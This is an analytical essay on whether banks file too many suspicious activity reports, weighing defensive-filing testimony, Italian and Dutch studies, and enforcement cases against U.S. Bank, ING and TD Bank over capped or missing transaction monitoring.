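GAO recounted in 2009 that law enforcement officials had told Congress a report may help months or years after filing, when investigators uncover what the subject or an accomplice was doing. If each report had a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming relevant to an investigation, a study done after one year would find that 1 per cent had been useful, and a study done after ten years would find nearly 10 per cent. Many of the reports in the database are also recent. Forvis Mazars puts the number filed since 1996 at more than 47 million, and about a sixth of them date from 2024 and 2025.

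A report can help without leading to an arrest. In GAO's 2020 survey, 61 per cent of those who used reports in investigations said they at least occasionally found ones that helped them narrow or drop an investigation. If the restaurant owner's file contains a plausible explanation for the cash, an agent may save weeks of work. Prosecutors may not know that a report contributed, because reports are confidential and an investigator may use one to locate bank accounts and then pass on only the account records. Counts of reports that led to convictions will therefore be too low.

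Investigators also use reports in bulk. Agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions for FinCEN's 2025 awards, and the teams on those cases had reviewed 16,172 Bank Secrecy Act reports, an average of 437 per case. When a team reviews that many reports, it makes little sense to call one useful and the rest waste. The average for ordinary investigations is probably much lower, because agencies chose these cases to put forward for awards.

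However, without some limit, the argument from later usefulness would justify even random reporting, because a bank that reported customers at random would also, over ten years, report some people whom the police later investigated. To show that the weaker reports are useful, a study would have to follow all the reports from one year and compare the people named in them with similar unreported customers. If the customers in the weakest reports came to police attention no more often than the unreported ones, those reports would add little except volume. The published usage rates do not include this comparison.

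The acceptable rate of use also depends on how much work each report takes. FinCEN estimates an average of 1.98 hours per report, excluding the time spent reviewing alerts. One respondent to its 2024 request for comments surveyed 15 banks with at least $100 billion in assets and proposed 21.41 hours instead. If the police follow up 4 per cent of reports, banks spend about 50 hours for each report followed up on FinCEN's estimate, and about 535 on the survey's. FinCEN objected that the survey lacked detail and did not represent smaller firms. That is a fair criticism of the figure as a national average, but very large banks file so many of the reports that the time they spend matters a good deal.

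### What the files themselves show

A reviewer can assess a sample of reports without waiting for outcomes by checking whether the bank had grounds for suspicion when it filed each one. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, carried out the best-known review of this kind for its 2019 study of the reporting regime.

British law sets a low threshold for suspicion. The Court of Appeal held in 2006 that a person suspects something if they think there is a more than fanciful possibility that it is true. The reporter doesn't need reasonable grounds for thinking so. The Law Commission still found reports in its sample that did not meet even this test. It recommended keeping the legal threshold and issuing official guidance on what suspicion means, which suggests it thought confusion was at least part of the problem.

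A report filed without reason for suspicion has a more serious defect than one that does not lead to an arrest, because even an honest bank will report many innocent customers. A file review can therefore establish that some reports should not exist under current law, which no usage rate can establish.

The results cannot establish why staff file reports with no stated grounds. Such a report may come from a reviewer who suspected nothing and wanted protection, or from one who had good reasons and recorded them badly. British staff have unusually strong reasons for caution, because an employee of a regulated firm who fails to report can go to prison, and a firm that asks for consent before handling suspect money gains a defence against prosecution. The results also cannot be applied to the United States, where the legal test, the form and the penalties differ.

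A report that fails the legal test may still help the police if it contains an address or account number they lacked. The chair of the British committee overseeing the regime wrote in the National Crime Agency's *Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs) Annual Report 2017* (2017) that reports supply information that law enforcement would not otherwise see. This is compatible with the Law Commission's finding about the worst reports, because the chair was describing what the best ones contribute.

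American evidence on the contents of reports is more anecdotal. In *SAR Quality Over Quantity* (2026), a former IRS special agent now at the law firm Adams & Reese recalls that around 2005 many reports described cash deposits or unusual but lawful conduct without connecting them to any suspected crime. In the former agent's view, some described too little risk to need a report. Cash deposits remain a large part of the work, as about 1.25 million of the reports filed in fiscal year 2025 mentioned structuring. FinCEN has since repeated that a bank needs to report such deposits only if it has some reason to suspect evasion.

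Maisha Horton, a senior IRS criminal investigator in Atlanta whom the firm interviewed, said that the narrative matters more than any other part of the report. A narrative containing only "suspected money laundering" does little for an investigator. A useful one sets out a timeline, explains how a restaurant's deposits, for example, differ from its expected takings, and repeats the account numbers, because investigators often search the narratives. On this view, two banks with the same suspicions about a customer could file one valuable report and one nearly worthless one. Poor writing is also easier to fix than fear of a fine. Some of the investigation teams that GAO interviewed in 2009 had noticed better narratives from local banks after agents explained what they needed.

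### What officials and bank staff say about motive

The only direct evidence that banks file reports they do not believe in comes from people who have done it or seen it done. The most senior witness is William Fox, then director of FinCEN, who told a conference of bankers and lawyers in October 2004 that "defensive filing" was one of the most significant challenges facing the system. He said that FinCEN had both empirical and anecdotal evidence of it, and that banks often filed on the advice of their lawyers or risk managers when the facts did not meet the legal standard (Fox, 2004, *Remarks of William J. Fox*).

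Fox partly blamed the government. That year a bank had agreed to forfeit $40 million in a criminal case over missing and inaccurate reports. Fox was worried by a trend towards treating compliance failures as crimes. He thought banks were justified in not wanting to take that risk, and would naturally protect themselves by reporting anything unusual. But he argued that the extra reports do harm, because they dilute the value of the rest and put information about innocent people into a government database where it does not belong.

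Fox said FinCEN was hearing too many stories of examiners who judged a bank by how many reports similar-sized banks had filed. If examiners did this, the number of reports was itself a target, and a bank could improve its standing by filing more of them without catching anyone. A bank that filed fewer reports than its peers would also add some to catch up, which would raise the average and put pressure on other banks. However, Fox was passing on complaints and did not say how many examiners behaved this way. The supervisors published their joint examination manual the following year, and it now directs examiners to the bank's decision-making process.

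Fox's testimony carries weight because it was awkward for him as head of an agency that imposed some of the penalties. He could more easily have presented the rising number of reports as a success. However, he did not estimate how many of the reports were defensive.

Banks gave GAO the same account in interviews for its 2009 report. GAO spoke to the five institutions that filed the most reports and 15 others, chosen at random from three groups based on how many reports they had filed in 2007. Representatives said their institutions filed reports they thought might be unnecessary, to avoid criticism from examiners. They were admitting to their own conduct, and their account matches what compliance officers said in the 2025 study of reporting and convictions. However, bankers have an interest in saying this because it supports their case for lighter rules. Federal regulators and some law enforcement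 officials replied that nobody could determine what part of the increase, if any, was defensive.

Banks still appear to have an incentive to file too many reports, despite the change in the manual. Jim Richards, who used to run anti-money-laundering compliance at Wells Fargo, told Butler that no bank had ever got into trouble for filing too much and that he doubted any would. Butler agrees that "when in doubt, file" remains the right policy for a bank, though she warns that AI will produce many more reports of uneven quality. Their reasoning is close to Takáts's, since banks are penalised for missed and late reports but not for unnecessary ones.

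Investigators say the volume of reports makes their work harder. Horton's colleagues in large districts download thousands of reports a month and must sort them quickly. "If everything is important, then nothing is important," she said. The law firm Adams & Reese, which advises banks on compliance, offers its own view that fear of examiners is the main cause of defensive filing, and that a sudden surge of weak reports after a penalty can look to a supervisor like poor control. Guy Ficco, who heads the IRS's criminal investigators, calls the data "often the first signal that something isn't right", according to the IRS. His view is compatible with Horton's, because a valuable report is still valuable in a large pile, but it takes longer to find, and some will go unread until the money has moved.

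Testimony from people on both sides of the system, given over more than 20 years, supports the claim that defensive filing happens. It cannot show how common the practice is, because a bank that files defensively has every reason to write the narrative as if the activity were suspicious. Better evidence may exist in the banks' internal case files. If a reviewer recommended closing the alert on the restaurant owner and a committee filed a report anyway without new facts, the case file should show that. An examiner could count such reversals across several banks and check whether they became more common after a fine.

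## Statistical studies of how supervision changes reporting

Researchers rarely see a bank's internal case files, but they can check whether it files more reports after an inspection and whether the extra reports are worse than the earlier ones, as they should be if supervision mainly produces defensive filing. The best data on this come from Italy, where the bodies that inspect banks also grade the reports.

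### Inspected and uninspected banks in Italy

Gara and colleagues studied 736 banks in 2012 and 2013. Inspectors from the Bank of Italy or from the UIF, Italy's financial intelligence unit, visited 325 of them. Only 25 of the inspections were mainly about suspicious activity reports. The authorities took action after 192 of the inspections, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine, and in 77 cases they did so because of failings in the bank's reporting.

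Inspected banks filed an average of 22 reports a quarter before the inspection and 40 after it, but a few large banks dominate those averages, and the median was two reports both before and after. Filings may also have been changing for other reasons. Gara and colleagues therefore compared the change in each inspected bank's filings, from the quarters just before its inspection to those just after, with the change at uninspected banks. In their preferred version, they gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, type, region, earlier filings and an index of how well each bank had reported in 2011.

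In this comparison, an inspection added 3.6 reports a quarter, or 18 per cent of the average for all banks. The chance that a bank filed at least one report in a quarter rose by eight percentage points.

The study uses two measures of report quality. The UIF rates each report from 0 to 5, using software and its analysts' judgement, and the bank rates how risky it thinks the activity is. Gara and colleagues counted a score of 3 or more as high.

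| Reports per bank per quarter | Average for all banks | Added by an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 20.0 | 3.6 |
| Rated high by the UIF | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Rated low by the UIF | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| Marked high by the bank | 12.9 | 2.2 |
| Marked low by the bank | 7.0 | 0.5 |

(The additions do not sum exactly because the samples differ slightly.)

By the UIF's ratings, about half of the extra reports were of high quality, the same as for reports in general. This is hard to reconcile with a purely defensive response. If a bank filed 100 reports, half of them rated high, and then added 18 defensive ones that all got low ratings, its share of high-rated reports would fall from 50 to 42 per cent. The study's estimate was a rise of three percentage points, with a margin of error of about six points either way, so a fall of eight points is unlikely. The response may still have been partly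 defensive, because nearly half of the extra reports had low ratings.

The share of reports that the banks themselves marked as high-risk rose by about seven percentage points after an inspection, but the UIF's ratings did not change significantly. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have believed they were finding riskier activity, or may have wanted to give that impression. The second explanation would be small-scale metric gaming, and is a reason for caution about any scheme that relies on banks to grade their own suspicions.

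Almost all of the increase came from inspections that led to official action. An inspection without follow-up added about one report a quarter, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and official action added another four. This split is clear only in the preferred comparison. In the two simpler ones, official action had a weak or insignificant effect on the number of reports. The most obvious explanation for the increase is that banks corrected real failings that inspectors had found, though fear may also have contributed, since a bank has the most reason to be afraid just after a reprimand.

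The inspections were not random, so the result depends on whether the controls capture the inspectors' reasons for choosing a bank. Filings at inspected and uninspected banks had followed similar trends over the previous year, which makes the result somewhat more credible. The main comparison covers only one quarter on either side of an inspection, too short to show whether the increase lasted. All four researchers worked for the Bank of Italy or the UIF, and the UIF was in effect rating the results of its own inspections. Its rating is an opinion about a report, not proof of a crime.

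### Italy after the 2009 rule change

Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about accuracy, using Italian data for 2009 to 2012. They studied a rule change rather than inspections. In 2009 Italy moved from fixed reporting criteria to a risk-based approach, which leaves more to the bank's judgement. They concluded that deterrence improved after the change but that banks reported more innocent customers.

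Nobody can observe a bank's threshold for filing a report, so the study estimated it for 103 provinces from the number of reports relative to recorded crimes that generate money to launder, such as drug trafficking, fraud and usury. It treated more reports per crime as a sign of a lower threshold. On this measure, the threshold fell every year, while reports rose relative to the volume of banking. Police reports of money laundering, which the study used to measure laundering itself, barely changed until a small rise in 2012.

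For false alarms, they used the UIF's own statistics on how it handled reports:

| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received but not analysed | 8% | 12% | 28% | 37% | 8% |
| Dismissed, as a share of those analysed | 8% | 21% | 13% | 4% | 5% |

The dismissal rate nearly tripled in the year of the reform, which is reasonable evidence that banks raised more false alarms at first. By 2011 it had fallen below its level before the reform. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute this fall to a new computer system at the UIF, not to better reports. A faster system would explain why the backlog disappeared in 2012, but it is less clear why it would lead analysts to dismiss fewer of the reports they had read. The backlog is a poor measure of false alarms because the unread reports may be good ones.

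The study had no data on the launderers whom banks missed. Its conclusion that there were fewer of them follows if banks' reporting threshold really did fall. But reports per recorded crime would also rise if banks bought better software, or if laundering grew faster than the crimes in the index.

The evidence on deterrence is weaker still. Police may record more laundering because banks report more of it, so the measure of laundering partly depends on the reporting it is supposed to help explain. The regression results are also described inconsistently. According to the text, recorded laundering was lower where the threshold was higher, which would mean that lowering the threshold weakened deterrence. The coefficients in the accompanying table have the opposite sign, and only that sign fits the conclusion that deterrence improved. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues do say that these regressions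 show correlations, not causes.

The two Italian studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Most of the dismissals came in 2009 and 2010, whereas Gara and colleagues' data start in 2012, when the rate was low again. Their method also compares inspected with uninspected banks in the same quarter, so it would not detect over-reporting that began at every bank after 2009. The provincial study can detect such a national shift, but it can't separate the effect of the reform from that of other changes in those years.

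Both studies could therefore be right. The reform may have produced a burst of poor reports while banks learned the new rules, and inspections may later have brought lagging banks up to the usual standard. The bank-level study is the better evidence on whether pressure from supervisors causes defensive filing, because it observes banks under different levels of pressure at the same time.

### Comparisons between countries and over time

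Penalties differ much more between countries than between two Italian banks. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compared the United States with the Netherlands, which had also adopted a risk-based approach but punished banks lightly. The maximum Dutch fine for failing to report was €150,000, and prosecutors settled most cases for between €175 and €11,250, whereas American banks had paid tens of millions of dollars. If fear of penalties causes excessive reporting, Dutch firms should have filed fewer and better reports than American firms.

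The figures seem to support this. Dutch reports, excluding those from money transfer businesses, fell from about 3,100 per million inhabitants in 2005 to 1,500 in 2007, while the rate for American banks and credit unions rose to about 2,150. Dutch firms report "unusual" transactions, and the Dutch financial intelligence unit then decides which are suspicious. It judged 48 per cent of the banks' reports to be suspicious. Unger and van Waarden estimate that Dutch courts convicted about 15 people per million inhabitants of money laundering each year from 2002 to 2007 (12 if the total is averaged over all six years), compared with about three in American federal courts.

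However, several other things changed at the same time. In 2005 the Dutch authorities raised the amount above which banks had to report certain transactions from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have reduced reporting even if banks' fears had not changed. The comparison also excludes money transfer businesses, which filed 88 per cent of all Dutch reports in 2007. Excluding them was reasonable because two large firms had recently come under the reporting duty and inflated the total, but it leaves only a small share of the reports. More than half of the remaining reports came from dealers in goods such as cars and diamonds, and banks filed only 5,900.

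The evidence on quality has similar problems. The Dutch unit could check reports against police, tax and social security records, so the 48 per cent partly reflects how much information the unit had. Unger and van Waarden give no figure from before 2005 that would show an improvement. The rise in convictions is hard to interpret because money laundering became an offence in the Dutch penal code only in 2001, so prosecutions would have been growing from a low base.

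Unger and van Waarden do not think fines alone explain the contrast. They describe American law as more adversarial in general, with harsher sentences and more lawsuits, so businesses learn to be cautious in everything they do. They therefore doubt that cutting fines for banks would be enough to produce Dutch results in the United States.

The Dutch exception did not last. DNB, the Dutch central bank, has since said that banks' reports of unusual transactions have "risen sharply", as banks worked harder to comply and DNB's powers expanded. This fits the idea that pressure increases filing, but the increase alone doesn't show whether the reports became worse.

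Takáts had evidence from only one country, the United States. Fines and restitution of all kinds rose sixfold there between 1996 and 2001. Prosecutions grew along with penalties and reports until 1999, then fell. To interpret that fall as a sign of worse information, he had to assume that the amount of laundering was stable, and he cited estimates that put it at around 8 per cent of GDP throughout.

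His model predicts this rise and fall, but he had fewer than ten annual figures, no comparison group and no statistical test, so anything else that changed around 1999 could explain the turning point just as well. He also counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so his data omit any case where a bank's report helped convict a drug trafficker and laundering was a lesser charge.

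### Profit pressure and under-reporting

A large number of reports can be a sign of neglect, although critics usually treat it as a sign of fear. Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, in *Dirty Money*, argue that a bank short of profits becomes less strict about suspicious customers. Launderers hear about it and move their business there. The bank then files more reports, even though it reports a smaller share of the suspicious activity that passes through it.

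One study used FinCEN's counts of bank reports about money laundering in roughly 3,000 US counties from 2013 to 2019. The public data don't identify the bank that filed each report, so the researchers gave each county the average profitability of the banks with branches there, weighted by deposits. They then tested whether reports in a county rose or fell as its banks' profitability changed, relative to other counties in the same state. When profitability was one standard deviation higher, counties had about 2 to 4 per cent fewer reports. Where banks faced less competition, the difference was 11 to 16 per cent.

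Local crime might explain both low profits and high reporting, so Gao and colleagues looked for a change in banks' finances that came from outside the local area. The shale boom brought a flood of deposits to banks in oil and gas regions, and many of these banks also had branches in other states. In counties outside the shale regions, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to the boom reduced reports by 4 to 9 per cent. The main results also held after controlling for reports from casinos and money services businesses, which should rise with local crime.

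These findings show only that banks under financial pressure file more reports. Gao and colleagues inferred that such banks are laxer from a statistical model, which estimates banks' strictness and their number of criminal customers together from report counts and penalties for laundering violations. The model implies that a fall of 0.1 percentage points in return on assets lowers the chance that a bank reports a suspicious transaction by about 12 per cent, and that the least strict tenth of banks have about 30 per cent more criminal customers than the strictest tenth.

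Defensive filing would produce the same raw pattern, because a weak bank can least afford a fine. Gao and colleagues tested this by checking whether fewer penalties followed heavy filing. Instead, where banks had filed more reports, banks with violations later held a larger share of deposits. They concluded that the reports reflected real criminal business.

This evidence is less decisive than they suggest. Investigations often take years, and a bank that knows it is under investigation may file more reports long before the penalty becomes public. A bank can also file defensively and still be fined, for instance for missing a launderer. They are more convincing in answering the objection that poor banks can't afford good software, because the relationship was strongest among the ten largest banks, and more profitable banks did not employ more compliance staff.

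If Gao and colleagues are right, the lower fines that Takáts recommends could make matters worse at the banks that most need watching. The same bank can also have both problems. Staff may file a needless report on the restaurant owner, whose account earns the bank little, while a manager finds reasons not to look closely at a more lucrative client. The total number of reports would then show neither problem.

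Enforcement can also change which banks do the reporting. Agca, Slutzky and Zeume found in *The Weight of Compliance* that stricter American enforcement raises costs most for small banks, which shrink while large banks expand, especially in counties more exposed to money laundering. If large banks report more readily than small ones, the number of reports from a county could rise after a crackdown without any bank changing how readily it reports. Studies of individual banks avoid this problem, which is another advantage of the Italian inspection data over county or national totals.

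### Telling a correction from defensive filing

A bank may file more reports because it has repaired a neglected monitoring system or because it is afraid of being penalised. To distinguish the two, a researcher would first need to judge the extra reports separately from the rest. The Italian ratings partly do this, but the raters should not know which banks had been in trouble, and ideally the researcher would also follow the reports for several years to see which ones helped an investigation.

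The dates of the transactions would help too. If inspectors discover that a filter never worked, the bank should search its records and file late reports on what the filter missed, so a surge of reports about old transactions suggests a correction. An increase in reports about the part of the business that the inspectors criticised also suggests one. If they found fault with wire transfers and the bank responded with hundreds of reports about cash deposits, the original failing would not explain those reports.

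Alert records would show how the extra reports came about. If a bank's old rule ignored cash deposits below $10,000 and its new rule catches the restaurant owner's, the report starts with an alert that the old rule would not have produced. If the rules are unchanged and the bank files on alerts it used to close, its motive is more doubtful. The change may still be a correction, because some banks set their threshold for filing too high, so one would have to read the reviewers' notes on those alerts.

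Examining other banks' filings after a well-publicised fine would be a particularly useful test for defensive filing. A fine on one bank gives its competitors a reason to worry even though they haven't been found at fault. If they then filed more weak reports of all kinds, that would be good evidence of defensive filing. A rise confined to reports related to the failing described in the penalty notice might instead mean that they had checked their own systems and found the same fault. The Italian banks that inspectors visited and then left alone are only a rough substitute because, unlike a competitor's fine, an inspection that ends without criticism is reassuring.

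The authorities already hold much of the information needed for such studies. A financial intelligence unit has the date and content of every report, and supervisors know which banks they inspected and what they criticised. They would need to ask the banks only for the alert records.

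## Enforcement cases on alert thresholds and monitoring gaps

Prosecutors can demand a bank's alert records. Several cases since 2018 have made parts of these records public, along with emails and memos in which staff explained why they limited the alerts.

These cases concern firms gaming alert thresholds. Customers do something similar when they keep their transactions under a limit they know about, and a badly designed monitoring system makes this easier.

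### Customers who stay under a limit

The 1.25 million reports that mentioned structuring in fiscal year 2025 record suspicions rather than proven offences. The evidence is stronger when the deposits fit a larger pattern. FinCEN's 2024 order against TD Bank describes funnel accounts, which receive several cash deposits in one area, often below the $10,000 reporting threshold, before someone quickly withdraws the money in another. TD Bank has no branches in Latin America, but in a sample covering five high-risk countries there and in the Caribbean, its customers withdrew more than $750 million from cash machines, nearly half of it in Colombia.

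Customers can also split money to stay under a firm's own limits. Cash App, a payment service owned by the American company Block, let people use "restricted" accounts without fully proving their identity if their transactions stayed under a certain amount. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), bad actors got round this limit by opening several accounts. The Dutch bank ING monitored each account separately rather than all of a customer's accounts together, so a customer could spread small payments over several accounts without making any of them look unusual.

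Nobody knows how common structuring is, because successful structuring goes undetected. Some large launderers don't keep their deposits below the reporting threshold. Da Ying Sze, who moved about $474 million through TD Bank, sometimes deposited more than $1 million in cash in a day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* on TD Bank. He gave branch staff gift cards worth more than $57,000, and the bank left his name off more than 500 currency transaction reports on his deposits.

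### Caps on the number of alerts

U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest American bank at the time of its 2018 settlement, used software that scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's advice, the bank set the system to produce a fixed number of alerts instead of reviewing everything above a certain score. That number fell from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while the bank was growing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* on U.S. Bank, which the bank's parent company agreed was accurate. The bank also ran 22 detection rules and capped the alerts from the six that produced the most. In June 2013 its monitoring of wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers (some perhaps counted twice), and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

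Another, less noticeable limit stopped the system from raising new alerts on an account for 90 days after a rule had raised one, even if the first alert had led to a suspicious activity report. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) cites a review of just three rules, which found that the limit had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth pursuing.

The bank limited alerts because it had too few people to review them. It employed 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period, and 32 in 2012, when it had more than $340 billion in assets. In 2010 staff proposed reviewing customers named in subpoenas and other legal demands, which would have added 340 alerts a month. The officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme replied that this was not practical until the bank had the staff to do it. A grand jury subpoena is one of the best signs a bank gets that investigators are interested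 in a customer, so the bank was missing important alerts as well as marginal ones.

It also knew roughly how much suspicious activity it was missing, because it tested samples from just below its alert thresholds. Between January and October 2009, staff tested 47 items, and 17 led to a report (36 per cent, although the officer's memo gives 26). In November 2011 an employee told the officer that the share of tested items leading to a report had averaged between 30 and 80 per cent for the four rules tested. Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but had nobody to review the extra alerts.

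In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. According to the committee's minutes, most of the customers concerned would cross the threshold later anyway. The employee who wrote the minutes knew this was a pretext. The supporting analysis used a small sample, and fewer than half of the customers in it had crossed the threshold.

The chief compliance officer and the anti-money-laundering officer both knew about the caps. An examiner from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks, had repeatedly warned bank officials against basing the level of monitoring on the number of staff. The OCC had documents from 2008 and 2010 showing monthly alert targets, but bank officials did not disclose that staffing determined the caps, even when asked about alert management. In 2013 newly hired officers drafted a presentation for the chief executive that mentioned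 the caps, and the chief compliance officer deleted the references. The former anti-money-laundering officer told a colleague that the programme was an effort to use "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC.

The bank's first attempt to remove a cap on alerts shows auditors that a score threshold can work much like a quota. After a new officer ordered an end to the monthly quota, staff replaced it in February 2013 with a fixed score threshold, chosen because it would produce about 500 alerts. The monthly total then ranged from 380 to 610. The bank appeared to have the kind of threshold supervisors expect, but the workload had hardly changed.

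The OCC later made the bank re-examine six-month samples of old transactions. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the reports, covering more than $318 million, to suppressed alerts. The full number of reports missed because of suppressed alerts must be higher, since the caps lasted at least five years.

Scott Tucker ran an illegal payday lending business that took in more than $2 billion between 2008 and 2012, and most of the money passed through U.S. Bank. The bank's alert caps do not explain this case, and a lower threshold would not have helped, because the system did raise an alert in April 2011 on an account associated with Tucker's brother. An analyst sent questions to the branch, where an employee was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship". With the 30-day reporting deadline approaching,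 the analyst closed the alert without an answer.

ING's Dutch business processed about 340 million payments a month in 2017. Its system generated at most three alerts a day for several categories of laundering signal, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation Houston* (2018). The prosecutors found that ING had based these limits largely on how many alerts its staff could investigate.

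ING ranked alerts by the percentage change from an account's normal activity and ignored the amount, which made the caps more harmful. In the prosecutors' example, a €10,000 payment from an account that usually handles €100 ranks above a €99 million payment from an account that usually handles €1 million, because the first is 100 times the normal size and the second is 99 times. When only three alerts a day get through, the larger payment may never reach a reviewer.

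Nobody can say how much ING missed, because its system kept no record of what it had left out and a new check would have meant reloading hundreds of millions of old transactions. ING staff admitted in an internal memo that "for years we have only monitored the tip of the iceberg", without sampling the rest. U.S. Bank did have test results, but suppressed them.

The prosecutors examined four cases in detail. Two supposed fruit and vegetable importers made 131 cash deposits totalling about €508,000, and the system raised one alert. A company that claimed to sell women's underwear put about €150 million through its account. The system raised 49 alerts about it between 2010 and 2013, and staff dismissed them with almost no investigation. Caps on alerts might explain why the system raised only one about the importers, but they cannot explain why staff dismissed those about the underwear company.

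DNB, the Dutch central bank, gave ING a formal instruction in 2008 and reported flaws in its transaction monitoring in 2016. Ordinary employees also knew of serious problems. In *ING pays 775 million due to serious shortcomings in money laundering prevention* (2018), Dutch prosecutors concluded that senior management was not fully aware of these problems, partly because three departments shared responsibility and none had a complete overview. They charged no individuals. ING paid €775 million, including €100 million that it had saved by employing too few compliance staff, a rare official estimate of what a bank gains from understaffing. The other €675 million was a fine. ING had little reason to expect one so large, because Dutch prosecutors had earlier settled most reporting cases for €11,250 or less.

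### What a cap does to the figures

An invented example shows why a system that caps the number of reviews can look healthy. Suppose a bank's rules pick out 1,000 accounts a month, of which 140 deserve a report. The bank ranks the accounts by score and reviews only the top 500, which include 100 of the 140. The bank then doubles in size but keeps the same cap and staff. The rules now pick out 2,000 accounts a month, of which 280 deserve a report, and the top 500 include 130 of them.

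The last two columns show the larger bank without a cap. In the first of these, the same staff review alerts in the order they arrive.

| Per month | Small bank, cap of 500 | Large bank, cap of 500 | Large bank, no cap, same staff | Large bank, no cap, four times the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts raised | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Alerts reviewed | 500 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Added to the backlog | 0 | 0 | 1,500 | 0 |
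| Reports filed | 100 | 130 | 70 | 280 |
| Conversion rate of reviewed alerts | 20% | 26% | 14% | 14% |
| Accounts that deserve a report but get none that month | 40 | 150 | 210 | 0 |

As the capped bank grows, its conversion rate rises and it files more reports, with no backlog, but the number of accounts it wrongly leaves unreported nearly quadruples. If a constant share of those accounts belongs to launderers, the amount of crime it misses rises just as fast. The bank that reviews every alert also has the same conversion rate as the one that falls behind by 1,500 alerts a month.

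The cap directs staff to the most suspicious accounts, which is better than reviewing alerts in order of arrival. But the uncapped bank could get the same benefit by reviewing its alerts in order of score. It would then file the same 130 reports as the capped bank. The only difference would be that an examiner could still see the 1,500 unreviewed alerts, which the cap hides.

### Transactions that no rule examined

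Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD Bank's American business, the country's tenth-largest bank, left 92 per cent of its transactions unmonitored, or 74 per cent by value. These 14.6 billion transactions were worth $18.3 trillion. From about 2011, its monitoring system excluded most cheques, transfers between TD accounts, and domestic automated clearing house (ACH) payments, the electronic transfers that Americans use for wages and bills. The U.S. Department of Justice acknowledges that the unmonitored transactions included lower-risk ones, and many were presumably salaries and electricity bills, so the total does not measure how much crime the bank missed.

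Gaps like this do not affect the usual measures. An unmonitored payment cannot raise an alert or join a backlog. Below-threshold testing will not find it either, because the tests sample activity close to an existing rule. To find the gap, somebody has to compare the types of transaction the bank handles with those that reach the monitoring system. TD Bank did produce yearly assessments of its coverage. The 2017 assessment correctly recorded that the bank had no active monitoring of domestic ACH payments, but later ones wrongly listed ACH as covered. FinCEN blames this on the bank's failure to check which transactions the system received. (TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements with the Justice Department, but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.)

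TD Bank also monitored Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, with rules that customers could hardly ever trigger. Its customers sent and received more than $75 billion through the service. In 2020 the bank added Zelle to two rules designed for wire transfers, which looked for more than $10,000 coming in or $9,000 going out over five days, but Zelle customers could not move more than $10,000 in 30 days. The following year, executives told the OCC that the bank had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. This was literally true, which shows how little an examiner learns from knowing that a rule exists. The bank had also switched off several rules for large business cash deposits in 2011, intending to recalibrate them, and left them off until late 2022. Sze's network was among those that benefited.

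Executives aimed to keep every department's budget flat. The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, although its profits rose by about 26 per cent. When staff reviewed the rules for high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". FinCEN found that adding every high-risk country to the cash-machine rules would have increased monthly alerts by more than 250 per cent.

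The bank still had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018, and its internal reports rated the investigation teams red. After a senior executive raised concerns in 2019, the head of anti-money-laundering responded in part by proposing to "identify opportunities to scale back review or investigative rigor". The teams' rating changed to green in 2020, after the bank added staff and overtime and changed its procedures. The extra staff were a real improvement, but reviewing alerts less carefully can also change a team's rating to green.

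The gaps were widely known within TD Bank. Employees proposed monitoring domestic ACH payments in 2012, 2019 and 2020, and an executive rejected the first proposal. The boards knew of some of the concerns auditors and regulators had raised. Executives had also studied the U.S. Bank settlement without changing their practices. One assured an oversight committee that TD Bank, unlike U.S. Bank, tested below the threshold of every rule, but the bank had largely stopped such tests by the start of 2018 and tested only one of its roughly 40 rules over the next five years.

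Three laundering networks moved at least $671 million through TD Bank. FinCEN says the bank wilfully failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. Sze, a convicted launderer, had tried many financial institutions and chose TD Bank for most of the money because, he said, it was by far the most permissive. His is only one account, but it supports the assumption by Gao and colleagues that criminals seek out lax banks. TD Bank agreed to pay $3.1 billion in all, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024).

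### Backlogs and percentage thresholds

BankersOnline reports that the backlog of unreviewed alerts at Block's Cash App grew from 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020, partly because Block failed to predict how many alerts its new customers would generate. Block sent some suspicious activity reports more than a year after the original alert. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *ABN AMRO pays EUR 480 million on account of serious shortcomings* (2021) describes a similar weakness at the Dutch bank, which fell short in processing the alerts its system generated. Such a backlog is a serious failure, but an examiner can count it and staff can still work through it. If Block had capped its alerts at the number its staff could handle, it would have had no backlog but might have missed more suspicious activity.

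Block's thresholds for bitcoin payments are closer to the practices at U.S. Bank and ING. Specialist firms trace cryptocurrency transactions and estimate a wallet's exposure, which is the extent to which its funds are linked to wallets with known criminal or terrorist connections. With one of the two firms Block used, a payment raised an alert only if the receiving wallet's exposure to terrorism was above 1 per cent. The company did not block the wallet until that exposure exceeded 10 per cent, according to Comsure's *NYDFS fines Block 40mm for AML cyber and consumer protection deficiencies*.

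A percentage threshold has the same weakness as ING's ranking. If a wallet is blocked only when, say, more than 10% of its funds are linked to terrorism, a $10 million wallet could hold $900,000 of such funds without being blocked, while a $100 wallet holding $11 of them would be blocked.

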